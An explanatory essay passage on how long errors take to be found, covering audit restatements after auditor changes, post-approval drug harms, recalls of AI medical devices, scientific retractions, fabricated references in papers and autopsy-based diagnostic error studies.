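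Companies are much more likely to restate their accounts after they change auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates US auditors. Its *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) reports that, from 2005 to 2024, an average of 29% of companies with Big R restatements had changed auditors in the previous year. In the broader population of companies, 11% changed auditors each year. About 3% of companies made a Big R restatement each year, so these averages imply a rate of about 8% after a change of auditor and 2.4% otherwise.

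Dunshee (2025), commenting on the finding, notes that a new auditor has no incentive to overlook past mistakes and may check more thoroughly while getting to know the company. But misstated accounts may also cause the change of auditor, because an auditor who suspects that the accounts are wrong may resign, or the company may dismiss an auditor who objects to them. The restatement then comes out a few months later under the successor, who gets the credit. Financial trouble might also make a company more likely both to change auditors and to misstate its accounts. The PCAOB's figures can't separate these explanations.

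Reverse causation also affects earlier research, most of which found better accounts at companies that had kept the same auditor for longer. Familiarity may help auditors, but companies with bad accounts may also lose their auditors more often.

Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, counted an auditor's years with a company only up to the start of the misstatement, so that the misstatement could not affect the count. They studied 3,465 misstatements from 2000 to 2013 and measured how many consecutive annual reports each one affected, counting zero for errors that companies corrected before the annual report. The average was 1.2 reports.

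Misstatements lasted 9.4% less time when the auditor had served the company for three years or less, and 6.4% longer when it had served for eleven or more, compared with four to ten years of service. Each extra year of service added about 2% to the duration during the first ten years but had no significant effect after that. These effects are modest, since 9.4% of the average duration of 1.2 years is about six weeks.

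The design may also exaggerate the benefit of new auditors. Singer and Zhang left out 2,318 misstatements during which the company changed auditors, and long misstatements are more likely to include such a change. If companies with a recently hired auditor switch again sooner, the study excluded more of their long misstatements, which would make new auditors look quicker to detect misstatements than they are. The study covers only misstatements that companies eventually restated, and doesn't record who discovered them.

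Andersen's fall offers a better test because its clients had to change auditors, so disputes over bad accounts can't have caused the change. Singer and Zhang studied former Andersen clients whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001 and continued past the switch. They matched them with companies whose misstatements began in the same quarter but who kept their auditor. The former Andersen clients' misstatements ended sooner. But journalists, short sellers and the companies' own staff were also looking harder at Andersen's clients, so not all of the difference can be attributed to the new auditors.

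In 2024, the SEC permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers for fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings (Ho, *SEC Issues Staff Statement to Assist Companies Affected by Permanent Bar*). The firm lost 149 clients in the second quarter, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup* (2024). Restatements rose from 434 to 479 that year, according to data cited in Jenkins's *Restatements* (2025), and former Borgers clients accounted for 41 of the 2024 restatements. Without those, the total would have been 438, almost the same as the year before.

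The Borgers case can't provide a second estimate of the detection probability, because the firm's clients were probably not typical. The SEC accused Borgers of fabricating audit documents, so errors that an ordinary auditor would have caught may have built up in its clients' accounts, and some companies may have chosen the firm because it was lax. But the case does show how much the yearly count depends on who checks the accounts. Zank (2024) reported that 140 companies, excluding SPACs, reissued their accounts in the first ten months of 2024, a nine-year high and up from 122 a year earlier. Much of the bad accounting behind the Borgers restatements dated from earlier years, when the same companies had looked fine.

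## Delays in finding the harms of approved medicines

Regulators approve a medicine after reviewing trials in a limited number of patients. If the trials did not reveal a harm, the regulator's assessment of the drug contains an error from the day of approval. Researchers can therefore date the start of the delay, which they often can't do for software errors. The end is harder to date, because a doctor may suspect a harm years before anyone acts on it.

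### Why trials miss rare and slow harms

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a share *p* of patients, and a trial with *n* patients produces no case. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the trial is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure, the true rate may still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, it could cause liver failure in 1,000 of them.

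If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the same trial has only a 26% chance of producing even one case. One case would also prove little, since some people develop liver failure without taking the drug. A trial that lasts a year can't reveal a cancer that takes five years to develop, however many patients it includes. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* also points out that companies choose trial participants selectively, so the results may not apply to everyone who later takes the drug.

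### How harms come to light

After a drug is approved, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes a reaction they suspect the drug caused. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) processes more than 2 million reports a year, according to Practical Neurology's *FDA Updates Adverse Drug Events Reporting Schedule* (2025).

Analysts search these reports for drugs that appear unusually often with a particular reaction. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio. The table gives invented numbers for one drug.

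| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

reporting odds ratio = (40 / 960) / (1,000 / 99,000) = 4.1

The odds that a report concerns liver failure are about four times as high for this drug as for the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.0 to 5.7, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

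The ratio doesn't mean the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* notes that the FDA's database has no reliable count of the people who took each drug, so it can't be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs. The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to liver failure. If a news story prompts another 1,000 people to report headaches from the drug, the ratio falls from 4.1 to 2.0.

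Some of these signals are false alarms. In 2023, the European Medicines Agency raised a possible link between suicidal thoughts and the GLP-1 drugs, a class used for diabetes and weight loss. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* found disproportionate reporting of suicidal thoughts for semaglutide, one of these drugs. But later studies that followed groups of patients did not support the link, according to *Beyond efficacy*.

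Planned studies of health records can include people whose doctors suspected nothing. They compare illness rates in people who took different drugs, or in the same people on and off a drug. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* tested the second approach on British records. In data from 1997 and 1998, the method flagged 14 associations, 5 of which were not yet on the drugs' labels. However, it missed the link between the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and tendinitis, which was already on the label, and detected that link only in data from twenty years later.

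### Delay in noticing and delay in acting

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) separated these two delays in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They identified products that companies or regulators had withdrawn over suspected harms, nearly all between 1953 and 2013, and searched the literature for the first report of each harm.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Products launched after 1960 |
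|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(Medians of separate intervals needn't add up to the median of the total.)

The first row is the closest to detection latency. The second includes time spent working out whether the drug was responsible, so some of that delay is justified. But for 71% of the products, the best evidence before withdrawal was only case reports, which suggests that formal studies did not take up all those years.

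Even deaths did not reliably lead to quick withdrawal. In *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015) examined 95 products withdrawn because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 47% were not withdrawn anywhere until more than two years after the first reported death. Regulators also disagreed with one another. Doctors recorded the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden allowed it again in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

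The 2016 study found that doctors reported harms sooner for newer drugs, and it suggests better monitoring as the main reason. But the way the drugs were selected would produce much of this trend even without better monitoring. A drug launched in 2005 could be on the list only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, while a drug launched in 1900 generally had to stay on the market for fifty. Among drugs launched after 1960, the time from first report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently, even though the same selection effect should have made it look shorter for the newest ones.

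*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by following all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or a safety communication. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

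Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, extended this to 560 drugs approved through 2019 and asked whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers had made a difference. They compared drugs approved before and after March 2008, when the law took effect, over the same five years after approval:

| | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|
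| Drugs approved | 164 | 396 |
| Share with a safety action within five years | 20.7% | 14.4% |
| Median time to the first such action | 3.1 years | 1.8 years |

The quartiles that Doernberg and colleagues report suggest that the median time to a first safety action fell mostly because late actions became rarer, rather than because detection became faster. About 5% of the older drugs had a safety action within 2 years, and about 7% of the newer ones had one within 1.8 years. In the rest of the five years, about 16% of the older drugs and 7% of the newer ones had a first action. Newer drugs may be safer, or some of their harms may still be undiscovered. Chance could also explain the drop from 20.7% to 14.4% in the share of drugs with an action within five years, and the study found no statistically significant change in the overall time to first action.

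Both studies measure the time until the FDA acts, so they can't separate delays in noticing a harm from delays in acting on it. The 2007 law could have affected either. It expanded surveillance, set timelines for negotiating label changes, and let the FDA impose the changes if a company refused, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

The share of drugs with a later safety action also depends on what researchers count and how closely regulators look. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), at a median of 2.2 years. That is more than double the share in Downing and colleagues' study, but it includes ordinary new label warnings, which the earlier study excluded. Of the 13 drugs whose makers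 had to examine safety in follow-up trials, 12 had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. The FDA may have asked for more safety data on riskier drugs, but closer study may also have found harms that would otherwise have been missed.

### Most reactions go unreported

In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies measured how many of the drug reactions found by intensive searching had reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median proportion that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

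Reporting varies widely even for severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff reported 72% of severe skin reactions.

These figures probably understate the problem, because researchers can check only reactions that someone has linked to a drug. A doctor who mistakes a reaction for an unrelated illness doesn't report it, and an intensive search may miss it too.

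Under-reporting affects latency as well as the count. Suppose a drug seriously harms two patients a month, and a regulator investigates after three reports. The average wait depends on the share of cases that doctors report:

| Share of cases reported | Reports per month | Average wait for three reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1.5 months |
| 15% | 0.3 | 10 months |
| 6% | 0.12 | 25 months |

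If reporting falls from 15% to 6%, latency rises by 15 months, even though the drug is no more dangerous and the regulator is just as diligent. Analysts comparing two periods therefore need to know whether reporting habits have changed. Statistical corrections for reporting delay can't fix this, because the missing reports never arrive.

Under-reporting also makes the first interval in Onakpoya and colleagues' 2016 study less reliable. They had no data on the delay between a reaction and its first appearance in the literature but thought it unlikely to matter much. If doctors report only 6% of cases, the first reported patient is on average about the seventeenth to suffer the reaction. This adds little time for a common reaction but could add years for a rare one.

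### Publicity and heavier use

Reports of adverse reactions can rise sharply without any change in the drug. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, tracked reports of adverse reactions to the generic. These reports averaged 6 a month before any news coverage, about 26 a month during a period of newspaper stories in early 2018, and 79 a month during four months of television coverage later that year. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from fewer than 1 a month to 24.

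Since the patients had switched the year before, the drug itself probably didn't cause the sudden increase. Some patients may have started to blame it for symptoms they already had. Others may have felt worse because they expected to, which doctors call the nocebo effect. Their suffering was real, but the news coverage contributed to it.

Publicity doesn't always increase reporting. Moore and colleagues (2020) describe a study of 100 drugs in which reports rose shortly after FDA safety alerts for 21 drugs. But when the researchers picked random dates without alerts, they found a similar rise for 25 drugs. Lawsuits also influence reporting. In a paper covered by RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, FDA officials told readers to expect more reports driven by litigation.

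Changes in reporting rules can also increase the number of reports. German reports of adverse reactions to drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder grew between 2017 and 2018, probably because companies now had to forward reports of non-serious reactions to the European database, according to *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*.

When more people use a drug, reports of harm arrive sooner and in greater numbers. Suppose a drug harms 1 in 10,000 users each year and doctors report 6% of cases. With 100,000 users, there are 10 cases a year, and three reports take five years to arrive on average. With a million users, they take six months. Detection looks ten times as fast only because ten times as many people are harmed each year. Doernberg and colleagues' results are consistent with this pattern. Among drugs approved since late 2013, those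 for rare diseases took about eight times as long to receive a first safety action, although the confidence interval was wide (2.4 to 28 times).

Heavier use doesn't explain all of the growth in reports. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, serious reports to the FDA grew four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions between 1998 and 2005.

### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, provide a similar record. Nearly all reach the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which lets a company sell a device similar to one already on sale without testing it prospectively on patients.

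Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to FDA recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% came within 12 months of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

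The early concentration of recalls is probably real, although right truncation could produce some of this difference because recently cleared devices have had time only for early recalls. Using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up, Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year and 91.8% had none after five. That means 3.4% had a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about 41% of the five-year total came in the first year. This suggests that problems got past clearance but surfaced quickly in use.

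Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, the share that lacked validation was 40% for private companies, 78% for established public companies and 97% for smaller public ones. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of recalls. Their devices may be in wider use, which would give customers more chances to notice a fault.

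The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a lower count of 43 recalls among 903 devices up to August 2024. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days. Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but the evidence for this gap was much weaker after adjustment for other differences between the devices.

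Ren and colleagues also searched for each device in the FDA's database of adverse events and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no entry in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Searching by name may have missed some entries, but spontaneous reports and public notices would have given little warning of many of these recalls. Recalls are also an incomplete record. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a company that corrects a faulty algorithm this way may leave no public record of the error.

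## Delays in correcting published science

A paper's publication date shows when an error entered the scientific record. If the journal later retracts the paper, telling readers not to rely on it, that date is recorded too, but the date when someone first noticed the problem rarely is. "Time to retraction" therefore includes the time taken to detect the problem, investigate it and decide to retract. It also includes many cases of fraud, since misconduct accounts for most retractions in biomedicine.

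### From first criticism to retraction

Problems in published papers can emerge when readers spot impossible numbers, other laboratories fail to repeat a result, or volunteers who search papers for duplicated images find them. Universities also investigate their own staff, and after finding one fraudulent paper they often find more by the same author.

Many critics post their findings on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Commenters there found that a paper by the editor-in-chief of a Polish sports journal cited 16 works that don't exist. In November 2026, the journal agreed to correct that paper and others by the same editor. Retraction Watch, a news site that also started the main public database of retractions, reported the agreement in *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*.

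The same month, PubPeer published figures on how long retraction takes after a first comment. Of the 59,843 papers that journals have retracted since PubPeer opened in 2012, 20,784 (about 35%) drew comments before their retraction. The median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months. This delay comes after detection, so it measures how fast journals and universities react. The figure excludes papers that drew justified criticism but that journals never retracted.

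Outsiders seem to matter most in correcting prominent papers. Dorothy Bishop's *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026) examines 800 papers with at least 100 citations that journals retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. It reports that 58% had PubPeer comments beforehand. Ten commenters wrote the first comment on 27% of the papers. A comment doesn't prove that outsiders found the problem first, because a university may already have been investigating in private.

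The reaction can take much longer than 10 months. In 2000, researchers pointed out that data from the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii varied suspiciously little. Retractions came more than a decade later, according to *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013).

### Whether retraction has become faster

Steen and colleagues studied 2,047 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. On average, journals took 33 months to retract them. Whether this was getting faster depended on how the papers were grouped:

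| Grouped by | Earlier papers | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 50 months (up to 2002) | 24 months (after 2002) |
| Year of retraction | 30 months (up to 2002) | 34 months (2003 to 2012) |

The first row is right-truncated. The researchers searched PubMed in May 2012, so a paper published after 2002 could be in the data only if it was retracted within about nine years. The second row avoids that problem but depends on how far back editors look. Steen and colleagues thought journals were both retracting new papers faster and going further back to retract old ones.

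They also forecast how many papers from 2010 would eventually be retracted, using a method much like the chain ladder. Journals had already retracted 151, and in the past 68% of eventual retractions had come within three years, so the forecast was 151 / 0.68, or about 221. But those papers had been out for only 16 to 28 months at the time of the search. About half of retractions come within 20 months, so a total near 300 would have been more reasonable. The low forecast contributed to the suggestion that the retraction rate might have stabilised.

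*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 million works published from 1992 to 2021, grouped by publication year. The share that journals eventually retracted doubled about every 5.6 years and reached 0.12% for papers from 2021.

The median time to retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about 2 years for recent ones. Much of the fall that Venturini and colleagues take as a sign of faster detection would have happened anyway, because a paper from 1992 has had 33 years in which its faults could be found, and one from 2021 only four. Retraction was also rare in the 1990s, so most faulty papers from that time could only be retracted late. Steen and colleagues did their search too early to record a 21-year delay for a paper from 1992.

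*Retractions in cancer research* shows the same pattern, with the average delay falling from almost 24 years for papers published before 1995 to 2.3 years for those published from 2005 to 2014. But *Retractions in Rheumatology* found no significant change across three periods since 2000, with median delays of 21, 16 and 17 months.

The rise in retractions is just as hard to interpret. Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued that journals had become more willing to retract. Far more journals were issuing retractions, but the number per retracting journal had not grown. The US Office of Research Integrity had also received more allegations but had not found misconduct more often. This was good evidence in 2013, but it predates the largest waves of retractions. Venturini and colleagues say they can't separate a rise in misconduct from better detection.

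### How paper mills moved the averages

Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of papers, many of them fabricated. When a publisher discovers that a mill has placed papers in its journals, it may retract hundreds or thousands of papers at once. The publisher Hindawi did this in 2022 and 2023.

In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) examined 46,087 retractions in the Retraction Watch database. Almost half of them came from Hindawi and IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many conference papers.

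| Publisher | Retractions | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 days | 64 days |
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 480 days | 541 days |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 days | 1,100 days |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 days | 1,081 days |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 940 days | 1,465 days |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 days | 1,825 days |

These figures give a mean delay of about 760 days across all ten publishers, or about 1,150 days without IEEE and Hindawi. Anyone using the whole database could therefore underestimate the delay at the other eight publishers by about a year. It is also unclear what problems IEEE was correcting so quickly, because 9,526 of its retractions come with little or no explanation.

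A batch of retractions can even reverse a comparison of delays. In Steen and colleagues' data, papers took longer to retract for fraud (47 months) than for scientific error (26 months), presumably because fraud is harder to prove. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found the opposite, with 1.4 years for misconduct and 2.3 years for honest error, because of the mass retractions of 2023. Of the 271 nursing papers retracted that year, 222 had been published only the year before.

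A sweep can raise or lower the mean, depending on the age of the papers in it. The invented numbers below start from a publisher that retracts 100 papers a year after an average of 36 months.

| What changes | New mean delay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 months |
| The publisher also retracts 300 paper-mill articles that are 15 months old | 20 months |
| The publisher also retracts 100 articles that are ten years old | 78 months |
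| Ordinary cases speed up to 24 months, and the publisher also retracts 14 articles that are ten years old | 36 months |

In the last row, 14 old papers are enough to hide a real improvement of a third. Some analysts exclude mass retractions. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) excluded them, including a batch of more than 1,200 abstracts from a single conference. This gives a better picture of ordinary cases but omits some of the largest discoveries of bad work. Analysts could avoid that loss by reporting the two groups separately.

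### Fabricated references in 2025 and 2026

Finding out how many errors journals never correct requires re-examining papers that nobody has complained about. In a small survey cited by Steen and colleagues, 5 of 125 authors who had published in a major medical journal said they had later discovered fraudulent data in their own article. That is 4%, whereas journals had retracted only about 1 in 24,000 papers for fraud. Five people are too few for a reliable rate, but even if the true rate were 0.4%, it would still be about a hundred times the retraction rate.

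Language models sometimes invent references, often by attaching real researchers' names to a plausible title. This kind of error is much easier to count because anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. The same errors have turned up in court filings.

Several audits have found such references in papers that had passed peer review:

- *NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference.* GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, checked 4,841 accepted papers and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Between three and five expert reviewers had read each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).
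- *Three language-processing conferences.* *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers among 17,842 from 2024 and 2025. The share rose from about 0.3% to 2.6% in a year.
- *Computing education.* *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, the number went from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.
- *Journals and books.* Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe an analysis by the journal Nature of about 4,000 publications from 2025. At least 65 had an invalid reference. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the year's publications would have one.

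The largest audit of individual references covered 2.5 million biomedical papers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found a fabricated reference in 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023, 1 in 458 from 2025, and 1 in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. These figures come from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

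Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used statistics to estimate how many references were fabricated. They tried to match 111 million references to known works. Some references failed to match even before language models existed, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they treated that share as a baseline and counted only the excess as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.3% have none now, the estimated share of fabricated references is 0.3%. They estimate that 146,932 fabricated references entered four collections of papers in 2025.

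The two large audits give very different rates. For PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, Zhao and colleagues put the share of fabricated references at 0.27% in August 2025. Topaz's team, working with papers from the same archive, found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%. The second figure is lower partly because it also covers 2023, when the problem was small. Topaz's team also excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and fabricated references are probably less likely to have one. The first figure would be too high if anything other than fabrication made titles harder to match after 2022. The number of fabricated references still undiscovered is therefore very uncertain, even though checking one takes only a minute.

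### What the checks caught

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many fabricated references got past two checks. About 79% passed the moderators of arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Among papers on bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, 85% of the fabricated references remained when a journal published the paper.

The second figure makes journals look worse than they are, because it leaves out papers that editors rejected over their references. One editor told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Grounded AI, the company that screened papers for Nature, flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in publications. This suggests that publishers catch most of them, although a rejected paper may later appear elsewhere.

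Far more fabricated references are entering papers, so none of this shows that reviewers have become worse at their job. Nobody has measured over several years what share of these references reviewers catch. Many reviewers may never have checked whether references exist, since authors had little reason to invent them. The escapes do show that fabricated references became more common before journals had a check designed for them. Experiments that plant errors in manuscripts test reviewers more directly than counting escapes does.

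Such checks are spreading. For ICLR 2026, another AI conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The organisers rejected papers with fabricated references. If other venues do the same, fewer fabricated references may be found after publication even if authors are just as careless.

### AI searches for older errors

Finding a mistake in a proof is much harder than looking up a reference. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses language models to check papers already published at NeurIPS, at ICLR and in a machine-learning journal. One model looks for objective mistakes, such as invalid proofs, wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second rechecks each one to remove false alarms. GPT-5 then suggests a correction if the fix is simple.

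Unlike retraction data, this design applies the same check to every paper, whatever its age, so differences between years don't depend on how long readers have had to complain. The second model can only remove false alarms, though, and can't catch mistakes that the first one missed. If papers have changed in length or style, the first model may also be better at finding errors in some years than in others.

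People still need to check what such tools flag. When Nature's reporters went through the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool rated most suspicious, they confirmed 65, found that 22 cited only real works, and couldn't settle the other 13. The tool was right in 65% to 78% of even its strongest cases. In the computing-education study, a conservative manual check confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates as fabricated.

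*GhostCite* (2026) tested how well 13 language models judge references on their own and found an average accuracy of 38%, worse than guessing. Its tool compares titles instead, and flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations in AI and security papers.

Precision also doesn't measure what a tool misses. Topaz's team validated its system on 500 records, but only to estimate how many of the system's findings were correct.

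As with software flaws, correcting what such a tool finds in old papers will make recorded delays longer.

### Many readers and weak duties to correct

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz's team found fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Many of the papers were only months old, and in many cases probably nobody had told the publisher, so the inaction may not reflect neglect.

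A paper from November 2025 that criticised PubPeer credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with an article he never wrote. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reported the error within two weeks of publication. A year later, the journal still hadn't updated the paper. A dental journal was much quicker. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, reported a corrupted reference to his own work in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March.

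Editors and researchers disagree about what a journal should do when a paper it published contains fabricated references. Two former editors of medical journals want the journal to retract any such paper. Topaz prefers a correction if the fabricated reference is incidental. Of the affected papers his team found, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* proposes treating fabricated references as misconduct when they serve as the paper's data.

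Public criticism seems to make journals more likely to correct or retract papers. Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* (2014) describes a comparison of 497 papers whose data someone had questioned. Journals corrected or retracted 23% of the papers questioned in public and 3.1% of those questioned in private. Critics may have publicised the strongest cases, so publicity may not explain the whole gap.

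Bishop says journals are reluctant to retract papers because a retraction can embarrass the journal, provoke a lawsuit from the authors, and take a lot of staff time. Most large publishers belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics and commit to its retraction guidelines, but they apply the guidelines differently.

Journals rarely re-examine what they have published, so outsiders will find many of the errors even when editors are as careful as ever. A high share of errors found by outsiders is therefore normal in science, and only a change in that share would be informative. The number of retractions is even less informative where a publisher sets a high threshold for retraction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls its threshold "extremely high" and keeps a private archive of papers it has removed. Its digital library opened in 1997, but its first recorded retraction dates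 from 2020, and 98% of its 354 retractions come from a single incident.

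## Autopsies as an independent check on diagnosis

Hospitals, unlike journals, once routinely checked their own work by performing autopsies on many of the patients who died there. An autopsy repeats the diagnosis by a stronger method, because the pathologist can examine the organs directly. Routine autopsies can also reveal errors that nobody suspected and that would otherwise stay hidden, whereas a drug's side effect usually comes to light only if a doctor suspects one. Most hospitals have almost stopped performing autopsies, and the decline shows what happens to a record of errors when an independent check disappears.

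### What counts as a missed diagnosis

Researchers compare the diagnoses doctors made before a patient's death with the autopsy findings. A *major error* is a missed diagnosis of the main underlying disease or the primary cause of death. It is a *class I error* if the patient might have lived to leave the hospital with the right diagnosis, as when a patient treated for pneumonia actually died of a treatable blood clot in the lung. It is a *class II error* if the right diagnosis would not have affected survival, as when doctors missed an untreatable cancer.

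An "error" in this sense isn't always the doctor's mistake. *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, the summary of a 2002 report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that some illnesses look unusual or can't be detected by current tests. Autopsies are also fallible. The cause of death typically remains uncertain in 1% to 5% of technically adequate ones, and reviewers probably agree only moderately well on whether an error affected the outcome.

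These studies measure escapes but not latency. They count a diagnosis as correct if doctors made it at any time before death, even if it came too late to help.

### Four decades of autopsy studies

Shojania and Burton (2004), in *The Persistent Value of the Autopsy*, summarise a review they published with two colleagues in JAMA in 2003. It pooled 53 series of autopsies performed between 1959 and 1999. The median rate was 23.5% for major errors and 9.0% for class I errors. Rates in individual series ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% for major errors and from zero to 20.7% for class I errors, partly because their patients varied widely, from newborns to people who had undergone heart surgery.

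These percentages apply only to patients who had an autopsy, and doctors may request autopsies mainly for puzzling cases. The team therefore modelled how the error rate depends on the share of deaths that a hospital autopsies, as well as on the year, the country and the type of patient. Shojania, Burton and McDonald (2002), in *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, give the details of an earlier version of the model. For a general US hospital in 2000, it reduces to

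share of autopsies that reveal a major error = 1 / (1 + *e*^(1.15 + 1.28*r*))

where *r* is the share of deaths autopsied, from 0 to 1. The result falls as *r* rises, presumably because a hospital that performs more autopsies has to include more of the straightforward cases. The table gives the model's estimates for two years.

| Share of deaths autopsied | Major errors per autopsy, 1980 | Major errors per autopsy, 2000 |
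|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.4% | 22.9% |
| 40% | 26.8% | 15.9% |
| 100% | 14.5% | 8.1% |

The AHRQ summary calls the effect of selection modest, because a 10-percentage-point increase in the autopsy rate lowers the major error rate by only about 12%. Over the whole range of autopsy rates, however, the major error rate differs almost threefold.

The selection of deaths for autopsy can hide real progress in diagnosis. If a hospital autopsied 40% of deaths in 1980 and 5% in 2000, the error rate found at autopsy would fall from 26.8% to 22.9%, a drop of about a seventh. If it still autopsied 40% in 2000, the rate would fall to 15.9%, a drop of about two fifths.

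After adjusting for these factors, the JAMA review estimated that major errors fell by 19% per decade and class I errors by 33%. Diagnosis probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for major errors runs from 2% to 34% per decade, or a total fall of 7% to 81% over forty years. In the 2002 version of the analysis, the decline in class I errors was not statistically significant.

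Two hospitals in Shojania and colleagues' 2002 report illustrate the problem. Each series covers 100 autopsies per year listed.

| Hospital | Years | Share of deaths autopsied | Major errors per autopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Bent Brigham, Boston | 1960, 1970, 1980 | 75%, 71%, 38% | 22%, 23%, 21% |
| University Hospital, Zurich | 1972, 1982, 1992 | 94%, 89%, 89% | 30%, 18%, 14% |

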